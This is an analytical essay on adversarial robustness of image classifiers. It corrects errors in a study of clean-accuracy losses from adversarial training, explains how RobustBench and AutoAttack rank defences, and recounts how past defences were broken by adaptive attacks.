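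The ten most robust models on each track avoid most of these cases, and their gaps are smaller than the track averages. They trail the median of models marked as using no extra data by 5.05 points on the main CIFAR-10 track, 4.90 on the $\ell_2$ track, 15.13 on CIFAR-100 and 4.56 on ImageNet.

These figures also depend on the kinds of model in the top ten. Three of the ten CIFAR-100 models are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, and they have the three highest clean accuracies on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page. Excluding them widens the mean gap against the best model from −21.21 to −24.62 points.

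Bunzel gives no matched gap for the top ten. On the main CIFAR-10 track, only one of them, a WideResNet-28-10 with a gap of −3.84, uses an architecture that Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured. The others use larger or modified networks, or ensembles, so the architecture comparison is weakest for the models that someone choosing a defence would probably look at first.

### Proxies and a wrong reference

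Of the 184 models with a matched architecture, 94 have a proxy. The most important proxy is WideResNet-40-8, which stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a much deeper and wider network common near the top of the leaderboard. Bunzel uses an accuracy of 95.34% for WideResNet-40-8, based on the 4.66% error that Zagoruyko and Komodakis report on CIFAR-10. The same table gives an error of 4.17% for WideResNet-28-10, so the proxy is less accurate than a network much smaller than the one it stands in for.

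This explains the apparent exceptions on the $\ell_2$ track. Bunzel reports that one defended model there, a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy, beats its reference by 0.40 points. That reference is a proxy, a smaller undefended network. He counts only this exception and one on ImageNet, but elsewhere reports that another $\ell_2$ model, with 95.51%, is 0.17 points above the same proxy. A third, with 95.54%, must also be above it. None of the three shows that a model can be defended without lowering its clean accuracy, because nobody has compared them with an undefended WideResNet-70-16.

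The same proxy produces an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel writes that the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its reference. This implies a reference of 75.13 + 20.21 = 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8. The largest matched gap on the track, −34.48, implies the same reference, since the least accurate WideResNet-70-16 on the leaderboard has 60.86%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis give no CIFAR-100 accuracy for WideResNet-40-8, but their figure for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, so a reference of 95.34% is about 15 points too high.

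The mistake makes the reported mean of −17.47 too negative. Six entries on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard use WideResNet-70-16, counting one with a small added component. Using the 80.75% reference for these entries changes the mean to about −15.2. Three ensembles that contain the same network may have the same wrong reference, and correcting those too would bring the mean to about −14.0. The mean for exact matches, −13.96, is the better figure to quote because it does not use the proxy.

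The ten exact matches behind that mean vary so widely that it does not describe the models at either extreme well. The smallest gap, −6.90, is for a defence published in 2024 and trained with 50 million synthetic images. The largest, −21.52, is for a defence from 2019. Both are WideResNet-28-10 models compared with the 80.75% reference.

### An undefended model among the defended ones

Bunzel reports that one defended ImageNet model beats its matched reference, by 0.39 points. That model was almost certainly undefended.

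The ImageNet table of Croce and colleagues lists 29 defended models and, in the last row, an undefended ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy. The 29 defended models average 73.01%. Adding the ResNet-50 raises the average to 73.12%, the figure Bunzel gives for his "30 robust models".

His matched gaps support the same conclusion. Subtracting a single reference accuracy of 76.13% from the accuracies of the undefended ResNet-50 (76.52%) and the least accurate defended ResNet-50 (55.62%) gives exactly his highest and lowest ImageNet gaps, +0.39 and −20.51 points. If he used that reference, the supposed exception compares one undefended ResNet-50 with another. Chance and small differences in testing are enough to explain a 0.39-point difference between them. The example command of Croce and colleagues evaluates an ImageNet model on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

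Removing this model changes the mean ImageNet gap from −17.88 to −17.99 against the best model, and from −8.52 to about −8.83 against the matched architecture. These changes are small, but the removal also reduces the number of defended models from 186 to 185 and eliminates the only ImageNet exception.

The error is awkward because the paper describes RobustBench as having no undefended baselines. Croce and colleagues list one on three of the four tracks, all except CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 table ends with its undefended baseline, which might have been a warning that the ImageNet table could too.

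He also calls all 30 ImageNet matches exact, but at least eight entries use modified or combined networks, such as a ConvNeXt with a different first stage or an ensemble of two architectures. He writes that he matched such networks to their "closest canonical base", so these matches are proxies by his own definition.

### The filter for extra data

Many undefended models at the top of leaderboards were trained on far more images than the benchmark supplies. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel recalculated the reference accuracies without models that Papers with Code marks as using additional data. The best accuracy stayed the same on every track, at 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 91.00% for ImageNet.

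This cannot be right for ImageNet, because Bunzel names the 91.0% model as CoCa, which used extra data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *CoCa* that the model has 2.1 billion parameters. They first trained it on two very large outside collections, JFT-3B, which has labelled images, and ALIGN, which pairs images with text from the web. They then trained it further on ImageNet to reach 91.0%. They removed 3.6 million images that closely resembled test data, so there is no suggestion that they cheated.

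Bunzel warns that the Papers with Code flag may miss some cases. The identical CIFAR values suggest it may have failed there, though they do not prove it. The label "no extra data" is therefore unreliable for the best-model references, and −17.88 is better treated as a comparison with a model trained on far more images. The median references change by less than a point when the filter is on, so they depend less on whether the filter works.

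### Old recipes and missing models

A reference accuracy can be too low even when the undefended model has the same architecture as the defended one. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 93.02%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), a later analysis of the optimiser mentioned above, reports 96.0% to 96.3% for undefended ResNet-18 models trained with variants of that optimiser. Using 96.0% as the reference would increase the accuracy gap of every defended ResNet-18 by about three percentage points.

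The same effect appears on CIFAR-100. The 80.75% reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 dates from 2016, and the strongest recipe in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* reaches 87.2% with the same architecture. Measured against 87.2%, the most accurate exactly matched defence would have a gap of −13.35 percentage points instead of −6.90.

The most accurate undefended model is not necessarily the right reference. Defended models might also have gained from the newer optimiser and augmentation method, AutoAugment, which RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page lists for only one of them. Training methods improved in the eight years between a 2016 reference and a 2024 defence, and we cannot use the published numbers to separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of the defence.

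The first value in the best-of-the-year series is also too low. Bunzel gives 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, but elsewhere he uses the 96.0% that Zagoruyko and Komodakis published in 2016. The error seems to affect only the model of Mądry and colleagues, since the 2018 average he reports, 87.14%, is that model's accuracy on the leaderboard. Its gap should be at least 8.86 points, not 6.43.

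### Errors that leave the averages alone

Some of the mistakes are in names and captions. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS, an ensemble by Bai and colleagues, with the smallest gap to the best CIFAR-10 model, −4.27 points. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy on RobustBench, which gives a gap of −4.31. The −4.27 belongs to an earlier ensemble by Bai and colleagues, based on adaptive smoothing, which has 95.23%. On ImageNet, he credits a ConvNeXt-B with a gap of −1.02 to the median, but that model's 75.90% would give −6.60. The −1.02 matches MixedNUTS, which has 81.48%.

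The figure captions contradict the tables more seriously. One caption puts every defended CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, although their average is 87.49%. Another says clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranges from 79% to 95%, although the average is 66.61%. Two captions put the median of the ten best undefended ImageNet models at 93.58%, which is higher than the accuracy of the best such model in the tables. The captions may be left over from an earlier version of the study. Readers should take numbers from the tables and check any individual model against the leaderboard.

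The mean clean accuracy of 93.65% for the top ten models on the main CIFAR-10 track depends on ranking them by AutoAttack accuracy. That ranking includes a model with 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but a best known robust accuracy of only 64.20%, which would put it outside the top ten. Ranking by best known robust accuracy instead changes the mean gap from −5.85 to −5.98 and does not affect the conclusion.

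### Results that survive

The faults affect the four tracks unequally. The table lists the averages that need changing and the values that follow from the corrections above.

| Mean gap | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, matched architecture | −17.47 | Between −14.0 and −15.2; exact matches give −13.96 |
| ImageNet, best model | −17.88 | −17.99 |
| ImageNet, matched architecture | −8.52 | About −8.83 |
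| CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$, ten most robust against best | −5.85 | −5.98 |

The central result holds. Among exact matches, every defended model on the three CIFAR tracks has lower clean accuracy than its reference. The smallest losses are 0.84 points on the $\ell_2$ track, 2.18 on the main CIFAR-10 track and 6.90 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the only reported exception disappears when the undefended ResNet-50 is excluded. Bunzel's statement that the gap is "universally negative" conflicts with the positive values he reports, but those values come from a weak proxy and an undefended model.

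The mean accuracy loss for exact matches is about 4 points on the $\ell_2$ track, 8 on the main CIFAR-10 track and 14 on CIFAR-100. It is about 9 on ImageNet, where the matching is looser. These averages are enough to reject a claim that adversarial training typically lowers accuracy by a point or two, but they are too rough to rank two defences whose gaps differ by a point, because the choice of training recipe alone can change the reference accuracy by more than that.

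Bunzel also concludes that accuracy falls most on CIFAR-100. This is true in percentage points, but the relative increase in errors is largest on CIFAR-10. If we add his mean gap for exact matches to the median reference error on each track, errors roughly triple on the main CIFAR-10 track, from 4% to 12%, because the starting error rate is so low. They rise by a factor of about 1.6 on CIFAR-100, from 22% to 36%, and by about 1.5 on ImageNet.

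His claim that the matched comparison "isolates the effect of adversarial training" is too strong. The comparison removes much of the difference in architecture, but differences in training recipe and data remain. It can easily understate the effect when the reference model uses an old recipe or the defended model was trained on extra images.

### What controlled retraining would add

Suppose that a researcher trains four models with one architecture and one recipe, two defended ($D$) and two undefended ($U$), with one of each pair using extra synthetic images (subscript 1) and the other not (subscript 0). The published gap against a reference $r$ then splits into three parts:

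$$D_1 - r = (D_1 - U_1) + (U_1 - U_0) + (U_0 - r).$$

The term $D_1 - U_1$ is the effect of the defence when the data are the same. The term $U_1 - U_0$ is the effect of the extra images on an ordinary model, and $U_0 - r$ is the effect of using the researcher's recipe instead of the one used for the published reference.

For the model of Wang and colleagues, the left side is −3.56 with the original WideResNet-28-10 as the reference. No value is available for any of the three terms. If the 20 million synthetic images would raise an ordinary model's accuracy by one point, and the recipes were otherwise equivalent, the defence would have lowered accuracy by 4.56 points. If the images would instead lower it by one point, the defence would account for a loss of 2.56 points. The four runs would provide the missing values for this architecture.

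If both models are trained with the same recipe, settings that suit adversarial training may leave the ordinary model poorly trained, which would make the gap look too small. Xu and colleagues found a faulty learning-rate schedule in backdoor research that shows how misleading a shared recipe can be. A careful study would also report a comparison in which each model is trained with the best recipe the researcher can find for it. The shared recipe isolates the effect of the defence, while separate tuning is closer to the choice a developer faces.

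*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* reports an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, so a few runs with different random seeds would be enough to measure an accuracy gap of several points.

In a controlled comparison, Mądry and colleagues trained one network with and without adversarial training and found an accuracy gap of −7.9 points, close to the −7.92 that Bunzel reports for exact matches on CIFAR-10. The agreement is reassuring but partly coincidental, since Bunzel's average covers several architectures and many later defences. Outside the standard datasets, *Useful Nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models also lose accuracy on ordinary medical images, though they do better under controlled changes to the images, such as added corruptions. The abstract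 gives no figure for the loss.

Bunzel proposes, as future work, retraining and testing defended and undefended models under one protocol, and training undefended versions of the large WideResNets that have no published accuracy. Replacing all 94 proxies would take fewer than 94 training runs, because many of the models share an architecture and each combination of architecture and dataset needs only one undefended network.

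## Reading a robustness leaderboard

Bunzel took all the defended models in his study from the leaderboard that researchers usually consult for the state of the art in image robustness. Its entry rules therefore determine which defences most comparisons include, and its layout influences which figures readers quote.

### Who may enter

Croce and colleagues set three conditions for a new entry. A public paper, which can be a preprint, must describe the method. The developers must give the maintainers a checkpoint, which contains the trained model's parameters, but they don't have to make it public. The model must also lack three features that make standard attacks unreliable. The maintainers then rerun the evaluation. They can temporarily list a model without a checkpoint if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark that entry as unverified and may remove it later.

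The three excluded features are:

- **Zero gradients.** Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel value. A model that first rounds its input to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so these attacks have no direction to follow even when a successful change exists. Evaluators can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), is hard to standardise because the right approximation depends on the defence.
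- **Randomness.** A model that makes random choices may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Evaluators usually average the gradient over many random draws, which often works but can still miss successful attacks.
- **An optimisation loop at inference.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for each image before they classify it. Calculating a gradient through the whole loop is very difficult or expensive, and evaluators usually have to build an attack by hand.

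Croce and colleagues argue that defences with these features often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. They chose reliable figures over a complete list, and they concede that this could bias the leaderboard. The rules exclude some defences that would have failed, but also some that work. Randomisation, for example, can improve robustness and makes certain mathematical certificates possible, so the second rule excludes defences with such certificates, which are stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack.

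### How AutoAttack produces a figure

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training.
2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradient.

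The second attack guards against a weakness in the first. A network can multiply all its output scores by a large constant without changing any of its answers, but this can make the cross-entropy gradient too small to use. The ratio in the second attack avoids the problem:

$$\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score for the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is positive when the model is right and negative when the model is wrong, so the attacker tries to push the ratio below zero.

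Each attack runs only on images that the previous ones failed to break. The software guide by Croce and colleagues gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and the first two attacks. The model classified 46 correctly. The first attack broke 19, and the second broke one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, still correctly classified. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%, so a better attack lowered the figure by six points.

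The leaderboard lists that model at 59.53%, which is higher than 52% even though the leaderboard uses all four attacks. The number of images explains the difference, because the standard error with 50 images is about 7 points. The standard CIFAR-10 evaluation uses all 10,000 test images, so a robust accuracy measured on a few dozen is too uncertain to compare with the leaderboard.

AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Square Attack uses less information than they do, so if it succeeds where they failed, something probably interfered with the gradients.

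Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the reduction came from Square Attack. When the maintainers restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the figure fell to 7.40%.

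### The columns

The table describes the columns on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page as of 2 April 2026, when the page listed 98 defended models and one undefended model.

| Column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rank | Position by best known robust accuracy |
| Method | Title of the paper, with notes on such matters as synthetic images and ensembles |
| Standard accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | Share of images still classified correctly after the four attacks |
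| Best known robust accuracy | Lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Whether AutoAttack gave its warning |
| Extra data | Whether training used additional images, usually not counting synthetic ones |
| Architecture | Design and size of the network |
| Venue | Where the paper appeared, usually with a date |

The warning column reads "Unknown" in 32 of the 99 rows, mostly for older models. "Unknown" does not mean that the evaluation passed the check.

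The "Extra data" column can also mislead. The top-ranked model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), trained on 300 million synthetic images, but the column marks it as using no extra data, and only the note under the title mentions the images. Bunzel's figure of 26.5% for CIFAR-10 models with extra data matches the 26 of 98 entries that the column marks as using it. According to the notes, another 22 used synthetic images, which brings the total to 48, or 49%. Extra data could therefore explain more of the missing comparisons than Bunzel's figure suggests, but it still could not explain about half of them.

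The difference matters for anyone who cannot obtain or generate millions of images. The highest-ranked model trained without extra images, collected or generated, is 38th, with 58.09% robust accuracy, against 73.71% for the top entry. The models also differ in size and training method, so extra images do not account for all of the 15.6-point gap. A reader who filtered the page by the column alone would still see the 73.71% model at the top.

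The data file for each entry includes the robust accuracy that the original paper reported, but the leaderboard page does not show it. For *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Croce and colleagues record a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%. Displaying both figures would let readers see how much the original evaluation overestimated robustness.

The page also omits calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21% among defended CIFAR-10 models and 4% for the undefended one. Most of the defended models were underconfident. Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards narrowed the difference but did not remove it. A company that sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would need to know this as well as the two accuracies.

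### Two robust accuracies for one model

The top-ranked model depends on which robust accuracy column a reader uses. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operator to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their averages. One MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack figure on the CIFAR-10 page, 75.28%, so Bunzel calls it the most robust model. But its best known robust accuracy is 73.10%, second to Bartoldson and colleagues' model at 73.71%.

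The lower figure comes from combining the PGD attacks in AutoAttack with BPDA. The need for BPDA suggests that the MeanSparse operator had interfered with the gradients. RobustBench names the model that each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 version of MeanSparse modifies, so readers can check whether the operator helped.

| Original model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, best known |
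|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.66% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points under AutoAttack, but by best known accuracy, all three modified models score below the originals. These lower scores remove the evidence for a gain. They do not establish that MeanSparse does harm, because two of the differences are only 0.61 and 0.41 points and every figure is an upper bound.

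The Stable Neural ODE entry has a larger correction. The defence adds a component that calculates features by solving a differential equation to a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, which has a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. The new model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points. Evaluators then crafted altered images against the original model and tried them on the new one. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 64.20%, below the original model's. The correction moves the entry from fifth place, by AutoAttack accuracy, to sixteenth.

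AutoAttack's warning would not have flagged every case. It appears to mark only Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, and neither MeanSparse entry on the CIFAR-10 page carries it. The absence of a warning is therefore not evidence that AutoAttack measured a model accurately.

The size of the other corrections gives a better idea of when to trust AutoAttack. Sixteen CIFAR-10 entries have a best known figure below their AutoAttack figure, eleven of them by at most 0.13 points. These eleven come from three papers on adversarial training, and the lower figures come from the original evaluations, which added one more attack. On CIFAR-100, the outside attack MALT lowered the figures for two of Wang and colleagues' models by only 0.01 and 0.06 points.

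The five larger corrections, which range from 0.37 to 11.10 points, are for the two MeanSparse models, Stable Neural ODE, k-Winners-Take-All and the MixedNUTS ensemble. All five models add an unusual component to the network or combine several networks. AutoAttack therefore seems to give a close bound for ordinary adversarially trained networks but a looser one for models with special components.

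For the remaining 82 defended models, the two columns are the same. This may mean that other attacks did no better, or that nobody submitted any. The best known column depends on volunteer submissions, and the page does not list unsuccessful attempts.

### Models and attacks outside the table

A model can satisfy all the rules and still be absent because nobody submitted it, and the page cannot show how many such models exist. The newest venue labels were from 2024 on the CIFAR-10 page on 2 April 2026 and on the CIFAR-100 page a day later. The software guide's tables had no newer labels on 22 May 2026. These labels date the papers, so the maintainers might have added some entries later. A reader would need to search for newer work before describing the leaderboard's first row as the current state of the art.

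Selection is stronger in the Model Zoo, the collection of leaderboard models that anyone can download. Croce and colleagues list 75 defended CIFAR-10 models in it, compared with 98 on the leaderboard. Some developers do not want their models in the collection, and the maintainers have not yet added others. The 14 lowest-ranked defended models are all missing, so a researcher who downloads the collection to study defended models in general will see none with less than 41.44% robust accuracy.

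The fixed perturbation budget also hides differences between models. The leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, although according to its notes seven use a slightly smaller budget of about 7.9/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) concerns larger budgets, and *MMA Training* (2020) aims for robustness that varies from image to image instead of at one fixed budget. Robustness at other budgets does not affect either paper's place in the main ranking. A full comparison would plot robust accuracy against budget size.

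Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. The software guide tests four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model scored 74.4%, while the three defended models scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog is an especially bad case, and the guide says adversarial training helps on average across the full set of common corruptions for CIFAR-10. Still, a company that expects to encounter fog more often than attacks would choose badly if it relied on the main ranking.

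### Three models that no other model beats

Ranking by robust accuracy also ignores clean accuracy. To use both, a reader can remove every model that another model beats on both measures. In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 page, this leaves three models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS ensemble | 95.19% | 69.71% |
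| Adaptive smoothing ensemble | 95.23% | 68.06% |

With AutoAttack figures there would be five, because the MeanSparse model and Stable Neural ODE would join them.

The first model has 4.00 points more robust accuracy than MixedNUTS but 1.51 points less clean accuracy. If $p$ is again the share of attacked inputs, the two make the same number of mistakes when $4.00p = 1.51(1-p)$, or $p \approx 27\%$. Below that share, MixedNUTS makes fewer mistakes, even though it ranks sixth.

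The third model survives by only 0.04 points of clean accuracy over MixedNUTS, or four test images in 10,000, and MixedNUTS is 1.65 points more robust. Four images are too few to justify choosing the third model over MixedNUTS, so in practice the page offers two clear options.

The last row shows the undefended model, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Both ensembles have higher clean and robust accuracy. A reader could conclude that defence no longer reduces clean accuracy and might improve it by about 0.4 points.

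That conclusion depends on a weak undefended baseline, a single WideResNet-28-10. Each ensemble combines a ResNet-152 with a much larger WideResNet-70-16, and its robust component was trained on 50 million synthetic images. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the defence with the effects of a larger system and more data. The baseline is also weak for its architecture, which had reached 96.0% by 2016.

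If the undefended model's clean accuracy were listed as 96.0% instead of 94.78%, it would become a fourth unbeaten option, because no defended model on the page exceeds 95.23%. Buyers would again have to decide whether attacks are common enough to justify the loss of clean accuracy. With the 94.78% figure, they would see no reason to consider an undefended model.

The ImageNet table has the same problem. The software guide lists ten defended models with higher clean accuracy than the undefended ResNet-50 (76.52%), but all ten use newer architectures. The three defended ResNet-50 models have clean accuracies of 64.02%, 62.56% and 55.62%, which are 12.5 to 20.9 points lower than the undefended model's.

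### Is the standard attack realistic?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that a fixed budget of 8/255 produces changes so strong that a simple detector can find them, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image by its coarse and fine patterns instead of its individual pixels. A simple classifier then learns to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. One version examines only the image, while another also uses the internal features of the network under attack. The attack's success after detection is

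$$\text{success after detection} = \text{success rate} \times \text{share of attacks that the detector misses}.$$

Lorenz and colleagues tested this on an undefended WideResNet-28-10. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the detector that uses internal features, with a random forest classifier.

| Attack | Success without detection | Success after detection |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0.00% |
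| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 47.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0% | 40.67% |

The detector catches AutoAttack, FGSM and PGD equally well but misses DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The results therefore seem to reflect how much each attack changes the image rather than a weakness peculiar to AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes FAB, which also looks for small changes, but runs it only on images that survive the first two attacks, and few would survive on an undefended network.

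The detector also sometimes flags ordinary images, which the success rates don't reflect. Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score of 96.76 for AutoAttack in this test, a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the detector saw equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, that score implies it flagged about 6% of the ordinary ones. A system that rejected every flagged image could lose almost as much clean accuracy as many defended models do.

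Larger images seem to make AutoAttack images easier to detect, but the fall in missed attacks exaggerates the effect. With the detector that sees only the image, the share of attacks missed on ImageNet fell from 11.00% at 32×32 pixels to 4.33% at 64×64. The F1 score rose only from 79.82 to 81.42, which implies that false alarms increased from roughly 34% to 39%. The detector therefore caught more attacks partly because it flagged more images overall. The F1 score of a different classifier, logistic regression, rose more, from 71.74 to 78.54.

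The benchmark's creators have a good reply to the detection argument. AutoAttack tests whether a harmful change exists within the budget, and it is not designed to hide that change. A detector is a separate defence, and a fair test of it would use an attacker who knows about it and tries to fool both the detector and the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues did not run such a test. They also attacked only undefended networks, so their results do not show how easily a detector would find successful attacks on the defended models in the ranking.

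Their objection to relying on small images is harder to dismiss, although there is some evidence against it. Seven papers have models in both the CIFAR-10 ranking and the software guide's ImageNet table. If we rank each paper by its best model, the two orders are the same except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. Seven papers are a small sample, and the architectures and budgets differ between the datasets, but the CIFAR-10 order seems to carry some information about robustness on larger images.

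Neither reply makes the leaderboard a test of safety in use, as Croce and colleagues themselves warn.

### Selective submission

Chatbot leaderboards give a clearer example of how submission rules can distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The study found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. These companies' models also appeared in more comparisons than open models, which gave them more data about users' questions and preferences.

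Private selection could also happen on RobustBench, without the maintainers' help. The test images and AutoAttack are public, so a team can train many versions, test each one in private and submit the best. If training runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten would score about 0.46 points above the average run. That is slightly more than the 0.42-point gap between the ninth and tenth models on the CIFAR-10 page. The maintainers would confirm the submitted model's score but would not see the other nine. There is no evidence of how often this happens, and it could not explain gaps of several points.

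Unequal access to test data is much less of a concern, because every team can download the same images and attack. But this openness also lets developers tune a defence until AutoAttack fails, without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly for this reason. The MeanSparse corrections show why such attacks are useful, but the corrections are not evidence that anyone tuned the method to the test.

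The maintainers could reduce private selection by asking each team how many models it trained and how it chose the one it submitted. They could also list the average and spread of each method's results over several random seeds. Both changes would take little work for teams that already have the results, but repeated training would take a lot of compute for the largest models, which are also at the top of the ranking.

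## Checking the reported robustness

The accuracy gap measures how much accuracy a model loses when a defence is added. A buyer also needs to know how much robustness the defence provides, which authors have often overstated. A weak attack or a favourable choice of which version of the model to report can inflate the robustness figure.

### A history of broken defences

Early defence papers mostly showed that existing attacks failed. An adaptive attack, designed for the defence under test, is much harder to withstand. As *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to evade ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and at least partly broke the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. Those seven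 made the gradient useless for finding harmful changes to an input, but such changes still existed.

Defence researchers responded by testing their own work more rigorously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and broke every one. Most added no robustness, because the attacks reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model.

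The team chose its thirteen defences before attacking them and published every result, so it did not pick out the failures afterwards. But it chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and kept only one where several seemed likely to fail in the same way, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the whole field. The researchers who proposed twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those who proposed the thirteenth did not reply.

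In the companion essay *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) reports that only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack. The other ten teams had tried to break their own defences and failed. Tramèr and colleagues found that such teams commonly reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen, The Odds Are Odd, proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores shift too much. The paper reports that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. The attacks tested either left the network abnormally confident or barely crossed the boundary between two labels, and the detector can spot both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these,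 and a more elaborate version caught 10%. After they refined the attack further, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the network's output changes abruptly. The gradient at any point therefore describes only a tiny region around that point. The defence is designed this way to mislead attackers who follow the gradient.

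In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately.

| Test of k-Winners-Take-All (clean accuracy 79.28%) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported by the defence's authors | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
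| PGD with automatic step size, logit-ratio loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, which needs no gradient | 20.44% |
| All four combined (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack restarted 30 times | 7.40% |

FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, so researchers who used only FAB could have reported no loss of accuracy under attack. Square Attack was the most effective single attack, so Croce and colleagues then restarted it 30 times.

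Each correction to the defended network's robust accuracy raises the share of inputs that attackers must alter before the defence is worth having. At 52.4% robust accuracy, the network makes fewer mistakes overall than RobustBench's undefended model once attackers have altered about 23% of inputs. At 18.50% the threshold is 46%, and at 7.40% it is 68%. The comparison is rough because the two models have different architectures.

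Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that combined the same defence, k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training. Its developers had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy. The attack reduced this to 0.16% by averaging each gradient estimate over 20,000 random changes to the image, which smooths out the jumps. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network of similar size without k-Winners-Take-All at 43.21%, so adding the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training would have supplied by itself. The relevant comparison was with the same adversarially trained network without the defence, under an attack strong enough to show the difference.

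### What AutoAttack changed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. They also tested nine randomised models, and robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for seven of those.

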